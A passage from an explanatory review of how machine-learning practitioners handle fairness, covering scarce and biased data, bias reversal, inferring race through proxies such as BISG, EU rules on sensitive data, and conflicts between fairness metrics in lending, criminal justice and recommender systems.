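The 92% does not apply to machine learning as a whole, because these practitioners worked in fields where good data are scarce, the interviews were about data, and the researchers decided what counted as a cascade. The attitude they described has lasted, however. About three years later, one of Zhao's curators called data "a second-class citizen in ML research", and others said that academic venues give little credit for building a dataset. People who expect no reward for careful sampling have a reason to use whatever data are already available.

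Sometimes suitable data exist but the team can't get them. Four of Pant's interviewees could not get access to the datasets they needed, because of confidentiality rules or because they worked for small companies and larger ones do not share their data. A software engineer told Boufaied and colleagues that his team could see only about 40% of the data from organisations such as banks. The team then can't train on the hidden 60% or check whether it contains the groups that seem to be missing. Information about users' race or sex is often the hardest to get.

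Money and time can be just as much of a barrier. One of Zhao's curators offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images but still struggled to recruit them. Another spent two years downloading material by hand because the site's rules forbade automatic collection. The expense and effort are hard to justify when few people would benefit. A third curator described clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of customers if the other 99% would be fine.

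### What people who build fair datasets report

Zhao and colleagues provide the most systematic account of these problems. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they interviewed 30 curators from universities and companies for 45 to 60 minutes each. All had built at least one dataset of images, text or both that was meant to be fair. The researchers did not impose a definition of fairness, and found that curators meant three things by it: the dataset should represent diverse people, the people involved in making it should be properly paid and credited, and the finished dataset should be open to inspection.

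They then sorted the difficulties by the phase of a dataset's life in which each arises.

| Phase | What curators do | A difficulty they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Decide the dataset's purpose and what fairness means for it | Diversity by race can leave less room for diversity by geography |
| Design | Choose categories and ways of collecting | Medical data often record gender as only two categories |
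| Implementation | Collect and label the data | The web has many photos from India, Japan and the US, but few from Africa |
| Evaluation | Check quality and usefulness | There may be no other fair dataset to compare the new one with |
| Maintenance | Release the dataset and keep it usable | Web links break, and a balanced dataset becomes unbalanced |

The second half of the taxonomy covers pressures that act in every phase, which Zhao and colleagues place at five levels: the individual contributor's outlook, the norms of the academic discipline, the organisation's resources, the law, and wider social and political conditions. A difficulty at one level can cause another elsewhere. For example, some curators stored only the web addresses of images to reduce the risk of breaching copyright, so their datasets decay when links break.

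The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking, because Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the 30 participants met each difficulty. The participants were mostly from North America and Europe, and all of them had tried to make a fair dataset, so the study offers little evidence about the larger number of people who assemble data without thinking about fairness.

### Does biased data always produce a biased model?

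People often sum up the danger of prejudiced records as "bias in, bias out". *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) showed mathematically that this saying is true under some conditions, while the opposite is true under others. Its main example is police searches of pedestrians for contraband, where the records show whether someone was carrying any only if an officer searched them. Similarly, a lender learns who repays only from the loans it grants.

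In an invented example, groups A and B have 100 people each. In each group, 20 people have a 50% chance of carrying contraband and 80 have a 10% chance, so the true rate is 18%. Officers can identify the riskier people by their behaviour, but they do not record that behaviour. Because they are biased against group B, they search everyone in B but only the 20 riskier people in A. They find contraband on 10 of the 20 people searched in A and 18 of the 100 searched in B.

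What a model learns from this depends on the label.

| What the model predicts | Examples it learns from | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person has contraband | Only people whom officers searched | 50% | 18% |
| Whether officers will search the person | Everyone | 20% | 100% |
| Whether officers will search and find contraband | Everyone | 10% | 18% |

The model in the first row rates group B as much safer than group A, although the police were biased against B. Officers searched everyone in B but only people they suspected in A, so the people searched in A are riskier than A as a whole, while those searched in B represent B accurately. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The other two models reproduce the police bias. The model in the second row imitates the officers, and the model in the third counts everyone they did not search as carrying nothing, which makes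 A look safer than it is. Medical datasets can have the same flaw if they count untested patients as healthy.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. In the model, officers search a white pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband, given everything they can see, is at least some threshold *c*. For a Black pedestrian the threshold is *c* − *τ*, where *τ* measures how biased the officers are. As *τ* rises, officers search more Black pedestrians who gave them little cause for suspicion. The average chance of finding contraband on the Black pedestrians they search therefore falls or stays the same. A model trained on the results then predicts the same or lower risk for Black pedestrians, while its predictions for white pedestrians do not change.

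The result also holds when bias leads to fewer records instead of more. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants will hire fewer of them, but those hired will tend to be stronger in ways that the records miss. The more biased the manager was, the higher a model trained on employees' performance will rate Black applicants, and the lower a model trained to imitate the manager's choices will rate them. Earnest's model for new student loans resembles the model trained on the manager's choices, because it allegedly imitated the company's underwriters.

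Rambachan and Roth checked the argument with records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped pedestrians more than four million times between 2008 and 2013 and searched over 350,000 of them. They deleted some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final models, to represent what officers see but do not record. As the simulated bias increased, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the two trained on the other labels placed more. This confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data, but it does not show how biased the officers were, because the researchers created the bias themselves.

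It helps practitioners to know whether prejudice affected who is in the data or how they were labeled, because the effects can be opposite. But bias reversal depends on strict conditions. The recorded outcomes must be correct, which they aren't if officers plant evidence on some people or ignore it on others. The theory covers decision-makers who apply a stricter or looser threshold to a group, and other forms of discrimination, such as stereotyping, may have different effects. It also assumes unlimited data, whereas a manager who hires very few Black applicants leaves a small, noisy sample.

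Reversal is also different from fairness. In the invented example, the first model's risk estimate is correct for group B but 32 percentage points too high for group A. If the officers had been unbiased and had searched only the 20 riskier people in each group, the model would have estimated a 50% risk for both groups, which treats them equally but is wrong for both.

The proof also assumes the model can use race as a feature, which the law may forbid. If other features reveal race completely, leaving race out changes nothing. If they reveal it only partly, the officers' bias against one group can alter the predictions for the other, and Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the groups can then move in the opposite direction. A model that could not tell A from B would combine the 120 searches and 28 finds and rate everyone at 23%.

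## How can a team test for unfairness without knowing its users' race or sex?

To compare a system's mistakes across groups, a team must know who belongs to which group. The lender that tested its model on 1,000 past borrowers could see how badly the model served the minority only because the lender knew which 100 borrowers were in that group. Many teams don't have this information. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 70% of the respondents who saw the question said that tools for checking fairness without each person's demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

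Companies that make software for American schools usually can't collect data on individual pupils' race or sex, because school or district policies and a federal law on pupils' records prohibit it. A few of Holstein's interviewees said their teams had tried using figures for whole regions or organisations instead. All of these teams soon gave up because they lacked the time and staff to work out a method, which one interviewee called "a fairly intimidating research problem".

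Another interviewee, who worked on tutoring software, described a problem that more staff would not have solved. A company may know the demographic make-up of a school without knowing which pupils use its product. Suppose 40% of a school's pupils are Black, but only the gifted class uses the software, and that class is 10% Black. A company that relied on the school's figures would overestimate Black pupils' share of its users fourfold, and so overestimate how much its results reflected their experience.

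A data scientist in automated hiring described a dataset that had only people's names and IP addresses, which show roughly where an internet connection is. The team matched these with a database of names, and a model estimated the probability that someone with that name in that region had a certain gender or ethnicity. The team called the tool the "SETHtimator", short for "sex and ethnicity estimator". The data scientist described it as "buggy", and the team decided not to use it.

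### Why the data are missing

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations for 60 to 75 minutes each. Most worked for American technology companies, and all had either tried to detect unfairness in a product or knew the rules on demographic data. The researchers asked them to describe successful and unsuccessful attempts to use such data, including what they had wanted and who had to approve it. They recruited through their own contacts, mailing lists, LinkedIn and news searches, so the sample probably leans towards companies that were already trying to detect unfairness. Even so, almost every participant said that getting demographic data was a significant barrier.

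Virtually all the companies that collected their own data knew users' gender and age, but few outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance knew their race, so most did not try to test for racial bias. A product manager in social media said that whenever the team presented an assessment, people asked, "Where's race?" One reason companies lacked this data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including race but not gender or age. Most participants worked in the US, but their legal teams largely followed European ideas anyway.

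Privacy teams also expect a company to collect no more data than it needs, and several participants recalled requests that were refused for this reason. The principle is hard to apply to these requests because a team often can't show that its product treats people unequally without the data it is asking for.

Discrimination law can also discourage companies from collecting data on race and sex. If a company measures a gap and does not close it, someone could use the measurement against it in court. One product manager said lawyers weigh the benefits of testing against the risk of the results leaking or turning up in a lawsuit. This fear was strongest where the law was unclear. American employers already record their employees' race and sex on a federal form, and hiring companies could often use those categories to check their models.

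Healthcare teams had fewer difficulties because providers often need demographic data for treatment. At one organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material on sepsis. They would have missed the problem if they had removed language from the records to prevent discrimination.

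Companies also worried that asking for demographic data would hurt their reputations. One manager imagined users asking why a firm already in trouble over data now wanted to know whether they were white or Black. Once the press has reported that a product is unfair, doing nothing can also look bad, and participants said companies in that position had started small, limited collections of demographic data.

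Consultants and companies that sell software to other businesses often never see their clients' data. Some tested a client's system on public datasets from a similar field. Others tested whatever they could. A team at one telecoms company tested for gender bias "because we can do something about that". This may reveal a real problem, but finding no gender bias is no evidence that the product treats races equally.

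### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Proxy inference means guessing a person's protected attribute from other data. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which American regulators and lenders use to estimate race and ethnicity. It starts with census figures on how many people with a given surname belong to each group, then adjusts them for where the person lives.

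Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group X and 30% to group Y, and members of Y are four times as likely as members of X to live in a certain area. If 1% of X and 4% of Y live there, then among 1,000 people with the surname, we expect 7 of the 700 in X and 12 of the 300 in Y to live in the area. Someone with the surname who lives there therefore has a probability of 12/19, or 63%, of belonging to Y. Any other percentages in the same ratio would give the same probability.

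BISG assumes that, within each group, surname and address are unrelated. This may be false. For example, many members of X may have the surname because they married into families from Y, and may live near those families. If members of X with the surname are twice as likely to live in the area as other members of X, we should expect 14 of them there instead of 7. The correct probability for Y would then be 12/26, or 46%, and BISG would have favoured the wrong group.

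The result is a probability, but a test for unfairness needs rates for each group. Testers usually set a cut-off and put everyone above it into the group. At a cut-off of 50%, a tester would count all 19 people in the first example as members of Y, including the seven who belong to X. At 80%, the tester would leave all 19 out.

### How wrong guesses distort the gap

Earlier tests had found that BISG tended to exaggerate gaps between groups, even though random errors in sorting people would make the groups look more alike than they are. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explained this exaggeration in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

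Their first example has 200 loan applicants, 100 in a rich area and 100 in a poor one. The rich area has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poor area has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one, so the approval rate is 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 percentage points. A tester who knows only the addresses, and assigns each applicant to the group that makes up more than 50% of their area, will count everyone in the rich area as A and everyone in the poor area as B. The measured gap is then 100 points. The tester's errors are correlated with the lender's decisions, since the members of B mistaken for A are the ones who got loans.

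Chen and colleagues proposed using the probabilities directly, so that each applicant in the rich area counts as 70% of a member of A and 30% of a member of B. In the first example, this weighting gives the true gap of 40 points, but it can give the wrong answer, as the table shows. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is an invented addition. All three use the same 200 applicants.

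| Lending policy | True gap between A and B | Gap with a 50% cut-off | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B over A: approves 80% and 70% in the rich area, 30% and 20% in the poor one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours A over B: approves 80% and 60% in the rich area, 30% and 10% in the poor one | 40 points | 58 points | 23 points |

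The third policy is the most worrying because weighting hides most of what may well be disparate treatment, the kind of discrimination the law forbids most directly. Half of the policy's 40-point gap arises because A's members mostly live in the area where approval is easier, and half because the lender prefers A to B among applicants from the same area. Weighting divides each area's loans between the groups in proportion to their numbers, so the effect of that preference almost disappears from the result.

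Chen and colleagues proved that the estimated approval rate for a group falls short of the true rate by an average covariance divided by the group's share of applicants. The covariance is between belonging to the group and getting a loan, calculated among people with the same proxy value and then averaged over all such sets of people. Under the third policy, the covariance in each area is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.042, and A makes up half the applicants. Weighting therefore gives an approval rate for A that is 8.4 points too low (56.6% instead of 65%) and one for B that is 8.4 points too high (33.4% instead of 25%).

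The error is zero if people with the same proxy values have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. A team can ensure this for an automated decision by building the proxy from everything the model uses, since a model that follows fixed rules makes the same decision for people with identical inputs. But the team would need to know the racial mix of people with each combination of income, credit history and so on. The census figures behind BISG don't include this, so the team would need another dataset that records both race and the model's inputs.

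To see which errors occur in real data, Chen and colleagues used about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. They hid the reported race and estimated it from the neighbourhood alone, because the public records omit surnames. Using a cut-off to assign each applicant a race made the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants look larger than they were, while weighting applicants by their estimated probability of belonging to each group made the gaps look smaller.

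The cut-off exaggerated the gaps mainly because it changed whom the test covered. It counted applicants as Black only if they lived in heavily Black neighbourhoods, where approval rates for Black applicants were lower than elsewhere. A stricter cut-off made this worse, and at 90% it left 63% of applicants unclassified, compared with 6.5% at 50%. Full BISG also uses surnames, which should make the guesses more accurate, so its errors may be smaller, but they arise in the same way. If a team uses both methods, a large difference between the results is a reason to distrust both. The true gap may still lie outside the two estimates, as it does under the second policy, where both are too large.

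Another approach avoids assigning a race to anyone. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) treats the problem as quantification, which means estimating what share of a set of people belongs to a group. Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants and refuses 100. If 30% of those approved and 70% of those refused belong to group B, the lender approved 30 of B's 100 members. Errors about individuals don't affect the result if they cancel out in the total. Some of Andrus's participants thought that using group shares might also ease objections to classifying people without their consent.

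Others did not want to infer race at all. A participant in hiring, where the real data are available, was "deeply opposed" to it, and one in social media would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent. Inferred race is better than self-reported race for one purpose, which is testing whether a company's users discriminate against one another. That discrimination depends on the race other users perceive, which may differ from a person's own answer.

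### How American lenders use BISG

American lenders use proxy inference more routinely than anyone else in these studies. The law requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race but generally forbids credit-card and car-loan companies from demanding it, though these companies still must not discriminate. Regulators also lacked this data, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, published its own method based on BISG. According to Chen and colleagues, the method supported a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company.

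The agency's example gave lenders a method they could expect examiners to accept. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people in and around the industry for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) and found that this was one of the few areas where regulators' expectations had made practice fairly uniform. Lenders still varied widely in how they used the estimates.

Chen and colleagues point out that lenders may ask applicants to state their race if they make clear that answering is voluntary and will not affect the decision. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't ask, and Black and colleagues conclude that having an accepted proxy created a "perverse incentive" not to. The law adds to this incentive, because a lender that collects demographic data has an explicit duty to test for discrimination.

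The conclusion is plausible, but interviews cannot show what lenders would have done without BISG. One of Andrus's participants in finance said that more reliable data could increase an institution's liability, so lenders would have had a reason not to ask for it even without BISG. BISG probably removed the pressure to ask anyway, since lenders could comply without better data.

The method also covers only race and ethnicity. In the 2026 interviews, lenders still had no equivalent for most other protected attributes, and one participant said data on disability was much harder to collect. One engineer said firms were "not very interested" in developing tests for other groups because regulators seemed satisfied with tests for race and sex.

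### Asking people, or letting someone else ask

Teams can instead ask users directly, but few answer. One of Andrus's participants said that very few people answered lenders' optional surveys, so one lender used the answers only to check its inferred data. A social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse. Most declined, and they wanted to know what the company would stop showing them.

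A low response rate can distort the results if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from group X and 500 of 1,000 from group Y, then asks them all which group they belong to. If 20% of approved applicants reply but only 5% of refused ones do, the lender will hear from 140 approved and 15 refused members of X, and from 100 approved and 25 refused members of Y. The approval rates among those who reply will be about 90% and 80%, a gap of 10 points instead of the true 20. Asking before the decision would prevent this distortion, though applicants may then fear that their answer will count against them.

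Companies had more success when they asked fewer people and gave them a reason to answer. Some practitioners reported collecting data on race in user studies, with informed consent, payment and strict legal review. Hiring companies used specially prepared datasets with reliable demographic records, usually from clients. Data from either source can show that a model treats groups differently, but the people in it may not resemble the model's eventual users.

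A trusted third party could instead collect users' race, run the comparison and give the company only the result. Andrus's participants described a similar arrangement, in which companies let external auditors analyse records without names, but also many cases in which auditors, consultants and suppliers had to work without seeing any data. An auditor can also demand enforceable public promises that the company will use the data only for fairness testing. But the auditor can't decide which groups matter or what to do about a gap, and Andrus and colleagues warn that handing over the data may leave nobody responsible for those questions.

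Encryption could remove the need to trust one body with everyone's answers. A common technique splits each answer into two numbers, neither of which reveals the answer by itself. Suppose three people got loans, and the first and third belong to group Y, so their answers are 1, 0 and 1. The company receives the random numbers 52, 17 and 80, and the auditor receives −51, −17 and −79. Each adds up its own numbers, getting 149 and −147, and the two totals add up to 2. They learn how many members of Y got loans, but not who those members are.

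There is little sign that teams use encryption-based methods. Andrus and colleagues discuss them as proposals from researchers, and Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that lenders lacked secure protocols of this kind. Several of Holstein's interviewees liked the idea but said much of the challenge would be convincing managers and policymakers that the encryption was secure and the benefits were worth the risk of a leak.

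Totals can also reveal individuals if someone requests enough of them. If a group's total is 2 with a certain person included and 1 without, that person belongs to the group. One bank in the 2026 interviews had a similar problem with an automatic tool that let model builders check for racial gaps without seeing anyone's race. The bank limited how many times they could use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could begin to work out the hidden data.

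### What European law now allows

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act used to make a narrow exception for bias testing. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the article let providers (the organisations that develop a system) process special categories of data where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The exception did not cover deployers (the organisations that only use a system) or anyone working on systems outside the high-risk list.

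The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers of high-risk systems may still process sensitive data to look for bias. Deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may now do so too if the bias is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, which can shut certain groups out of services. The article doesn't require these newly included organisations to look for bias.

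Everyone who relies on the exception must meet the same conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough for the purpose.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and only authorised people have access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
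- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Two of these conditions could interfere with the methods above. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out giving the data to an outside auditor. Deleting the data makes sense for privacy, but a team that retrains its model a year later may have to collect the data again to check whether the bias has returned.

The objection to any such exception is that it creates new stores of very private information, which thieves can steal and companies can use for other purposes. Some of Andrus's participants in less regulated industries doubted that their companies would keep the data apart from other work. The EU's data-protection authorities accepted the extension in principle, according to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*, but objected to a draft that allowed processing where it was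 "necessary and proportionate". They wanted to restore the words "strictly necessary", which are in the final law. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), still lists sensitive data among the areas where the law weakens or complicates safeguards.

People also suffer when nobody can measure bias. The data-protection authorities acknowledge this risk, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. But this is a convincing reason to collect data only if the company acts on what it finds. During the covid-19 pandemic, opponents of collecting racial data argued that, without a commitment to reverse health inequalities, the figures would mostly help people blame disadvantaged communities for their own illness. Andrus and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide what they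 want to achieve, and which teams will have the power to achieve it, before they collect anything.

Collecting less data would also weaken the objection. A company with ten million users could measure a difference in approval rates between two groups to within about four or five percentage points using random samples of 1,000 people from each. To find enough members of a rare group, the company would have to ask far more people, the same problem that the essay-scoring team faced.

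## How do teams choose a measure when fairness criteria conflict?

A team that knows which group each user belongs to still has to decide what to compare across groups. It could compare how many people the model turns down, how often those refusals are justified, or how many deserving people it turns down by mistake. A model can look fair on one comparison and unfair on another, and when groups have different base rates, no ordinary model can look fair on all of them. Some practitioners run into this conflict, but many others have no measure that suits their product.

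### Four criteria for one lender

Suppose a model predicts which loan applicants will default, and the lender refuses everyone the model flags. If everyone got a loan, 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A would default, as would 200 of the 1,000 in group B. (Real default rates are usually much lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) In each group, the model flags 80% of the applicants who would default, and 80% of those it flags would default.

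A lending model can catch 80% of defaulters in each of two groups, and be right about 80% of the people it flags in each, yet still refuse reliable borrowers at different rates. In one example, group A has 500 defaulters and 500 reliable borrowers. The model catches 400 of the defaulters and flags 500 people in all, so the lender refuses 100 reliable borrowers, or 20%. Group B has 200 defaulters and 800 reliable borrowers. The model catches 160 of the defaulters and flags 200 people in all, so the lender refuses 40 reliable borrowers, or 5%. A reliable borrower from A is four times as likely to be refused as one from B.

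The usual fairness criteria are all calculated from the same four counts. True positives (TP) are defaulters the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are defaulters it misses. False positives (FP) are reliable borrowers it flags, and true negatives (TN) are reliable borrowers it lets through.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The selection rate: the share of all applicants whom the model flags | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 50% | 20% |
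| Equal true-positive rates | The share of defaulters whom the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equal false-positive rates | The share of reliable borrowers whom the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| Predictive parity | The positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged applicants who would default | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

The lender may tell a regulator that a flag means the same thing in both groups, while a reliable borrower from A objects that people like her are wrongly refused far more often than reliable borrowers from B, and both would be right. Someone who cares mainly about who gets credit will notice that the lender refuses half of A and a fifth of B. Which criterion matters most also depends on what a positive prediction leads to. If the model chose people for job interviews, qualified candidates would care most about the true-positive rate,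 because it would be their chance of getting an interview.

### Why the criteria collide

The link between these rates is simple arithmetic. Call a group's base rate *p*, its true-positive rate TPR and its false-positive rate FPR. In a group of *N* people, *pN* will default, and the model correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. When PPV is 80%, for example, that is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would repay gives the false-positive rate:

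FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true-positive rate, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ, so groups with different base rates must have different false-positive rates. A team can equalise any two of the three rates if it accepts a gap in the third. For instance, the lender could have a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% PPV in both groups, but only with a model that caught 20% of A's defaulters and 80% of B's.

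*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Both claims were right. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. With those base rates, a tool with equal PPV and equal true-positive rates would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also gave high-risk ratings to a larger share of black reoffenders than white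 ones.

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for these tools in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be true cases. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

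The lender's figures show why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose defaulters score 80% on average in both groups. Reliable borrowers must then average 20% in group A, to bring the overall average to 50%, and 5% in group B, to bring it to 20%. The averages for defaulters and for reliable borrowers can both match across groups only if every defaulter scores 100% and every reliable borrower scores zero. This is true however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge who estimates risk.

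Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The size of the conflict therefore depends on the gap between base rates. If the lender's base rates were 22% and 20%, the same model would have false-positive rates of 5.6% and 5%, a difference few people would object to.

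A model that makes yes-or-no predictions can also avoid the conflict between PPV and false-positive rates if it never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is then 100% and its false-positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses many true cases. Demographic parity is harder to reconcile with the other criteria, because even a perfect model would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. All these calculations also use recorded base rates, so if biased labels have inflated one group's rate, a team could find predictive parity in its data and still be treating that group unfairly.

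### Moving the cut-off

A team that uses scores can shift the inequality between groups from one rate to another by changing the cut-off, the score at which it flags people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, 26.7% of A's negative cases are false positives, compared with 9.3% of B's, and the model misses 28.2% of A's positive cases and 52.6% of B's. Lowering B's cut-off to 0.30 brings its false-positive rate to 26.9% and its miss rate to 26.6%, both close to A's. But it follows from the identity that only about 54% of the positive predictions in B would then be correct, down from 68.5%, while the figure for A stays at 73.1%.

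This remedy may also be illegal, because a different cut-off for each race is a form of disparate treatment.

A team that aims only to equalize one error rate across groups can make poor choices. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a court could sometimes lower black defendants' false-positive rate by making its predictions about them worse. If the cut-off for detention is above the group's average risk, less precise estimates fall closer to that average, so fewer people exceed the cut-off. The court could equalize false-positive rates this way, but it would detain people by chance rather than because they were the riskiest.

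The false-positive rate can also fall when nobody's treatment has improved. If the lender in the first example attracted another 500 reliable applicants from group A and approved them all, A's false-positive rate would drop from 20% to 10%, even though the lender would still be refusing the same 100 reliable applicants.

### Deciding which mistake matters more

Mathematics can show that fairness criteria conflict, but a team still has to decide which one to give up. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, watched teams try to decide. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, working on products such as chatbots, text prediction, meeting summaries and fraud detection. They first interviewed a product manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. Seven teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops, in which a researcher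 helped them plan a disaggregated evaluation of their own system.

The workshops followed the process in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021). Each team had to decide what good performance meant and how to measure it, which uses and places to consider, which people and groups to focus on, what data it would need and how to judge the result. Because the researchers watched people make these choices, the study provides better evidence about them than interviews alone would, though a workshop run by a researcher allows more time for deliberation than a normal working week. The teams had two to six weeks between workshops and were encouraged to continue by themselves, but none discussed the questions in that time.

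The fraud-detection team, whose model checked payments on money-transfer platforms, had the sharpest dispute. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side wanted it to flag fewer clients. One practitioner said the argument "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team made the two sides meet and eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view". Its technical manager said the customer, in this case the companies that ran the platforms, defined the best metric.

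Nobody asked the people whose payments the system might block by mistake, although they would care most about the false-positive rate. The agreement also covered only overall performance. When the workshop turned to fairness, the team could not choose a metric without going back to the same parties.

Other researchers have tried bringing affected people into the choice. *EARN Fairness* (2024) notes that there are more than 20 popular fairness metrics and sets out a procedure in which people with no knowledge of AI learn what the metrics mean, state their own preferences and then negotiate a joint choice. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants started from their own plain-language ideas of fairness instead of picking from a list. With a prototype tool and help from researchers, they turned these ideas into criteria that a team could calculate.

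These methods give a say to people whom the fraud team left out, but they can't make all three rates equal. A negotiation between the lender and its applicants could settle only which two should be equal, and participants ought to know that before they start.

### When no measure fits

The impossibility results apply to products that make a prediction about each person and whose makers later learn whether the prediction was right. Lending, fraud detection and criminal justice roughly fit this description, but many of the products in the interview studies do not.

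Holstein and colleagues asked only 26% of their survey respondents, about 69 people, how accurate it was to say that their team had fairness metrics or performance targets. About 16 of them (23%) called it very or extremely accurate. Slightly fewer, 20%, said the same about running automated fairness tests. Even among teams for which the question was relevant, most seem to have had no fairness metrics or targets to monitor.

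Several of the interviewees' teams had searched the research literature for a suitable fairness metric and found none. Most published metrics dealt with allocative harms, such as unfair loan decisions, whereas many problems in search, image captioning and chat are representational. One search team found that the query "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men. It could have aimed for equal numbers of men and women, the proportions among actual chief executives, or something in between. True-positive rates could not settle the choice, because there is no correct set of pictures. When the team tried some changes, user studies showed that many people disliked the idea of a company "manipulating" the results and expected a search engine to show society as it is.

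Ordinary performance metrics don't always help either. In workshops run by Madaio and colleagues, a few teams had a standard metric, such as word error rate for speech recognition, which is based on how many words the software gets wrong and is straightforward to compare across groups. Most teams had no such standard and spent much of the workshops discussing what good performance was. One text-prediction team normally counted how often users accepted its suggestions, but a member objected that "usage is not a success metric", since people may accept poor or offensive suggestions. The team created new measures of output quality and of how bad the worst failures were. Four of the seven teams that created or considered new measures then had trouble agreeing whether to use these or the familiar ones.

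Several more recent studies examine recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or products that each person sees. Smith and Beattie (2022), in *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, explain why the standard fairness criteria fit these systems badly. A recommendation has no yes-or-no answer to check later, so teams usually treat a click as a sign that it was right. Teams also have to consider fairness both to the people who receive recommendations and to the people whose work the system recommends.

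Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023), in *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems*, built a decision tree from 24 papers on such metrics and tried it out in 15 interviews. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) describes these interviews, all with Spotify staff, more fully. One practitioner wanted to know whether recommendations reinforced stereotypes about countries. They started with measures for listeners, then realised that measures for artists might work equally well. Another wanted to check whether little-known artists got too little exposure, and could compare their exposure with either a target or that of another group of little-known artists.

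The choice of comparison can change whether a system appears fair. Suppose little-known folk artists and little-known jazz artists each supply 20% of a music service's tracks and each get 5% of its recommendations. The two groups get equal shares of recommendations, but each gets a quarter of what would match its share of tracks.

Four practitioners said it was easy to choose between group fairness, which compares groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar treatment, but all four chose the one that fit their problem less well. Another participant, unsure which objective to pick, took the "easiest path", a measure of usefulness to users, because it resembled the company's business goals and a product manager would accept it more readily. Smith accepts such reasons as valid, since a metric that nobody understands is unlikely to change a decision, but a team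 still has to check that the easy metric measures the problem it started with. The interviews come from one company and were not recorded, so Smith worked from notes.

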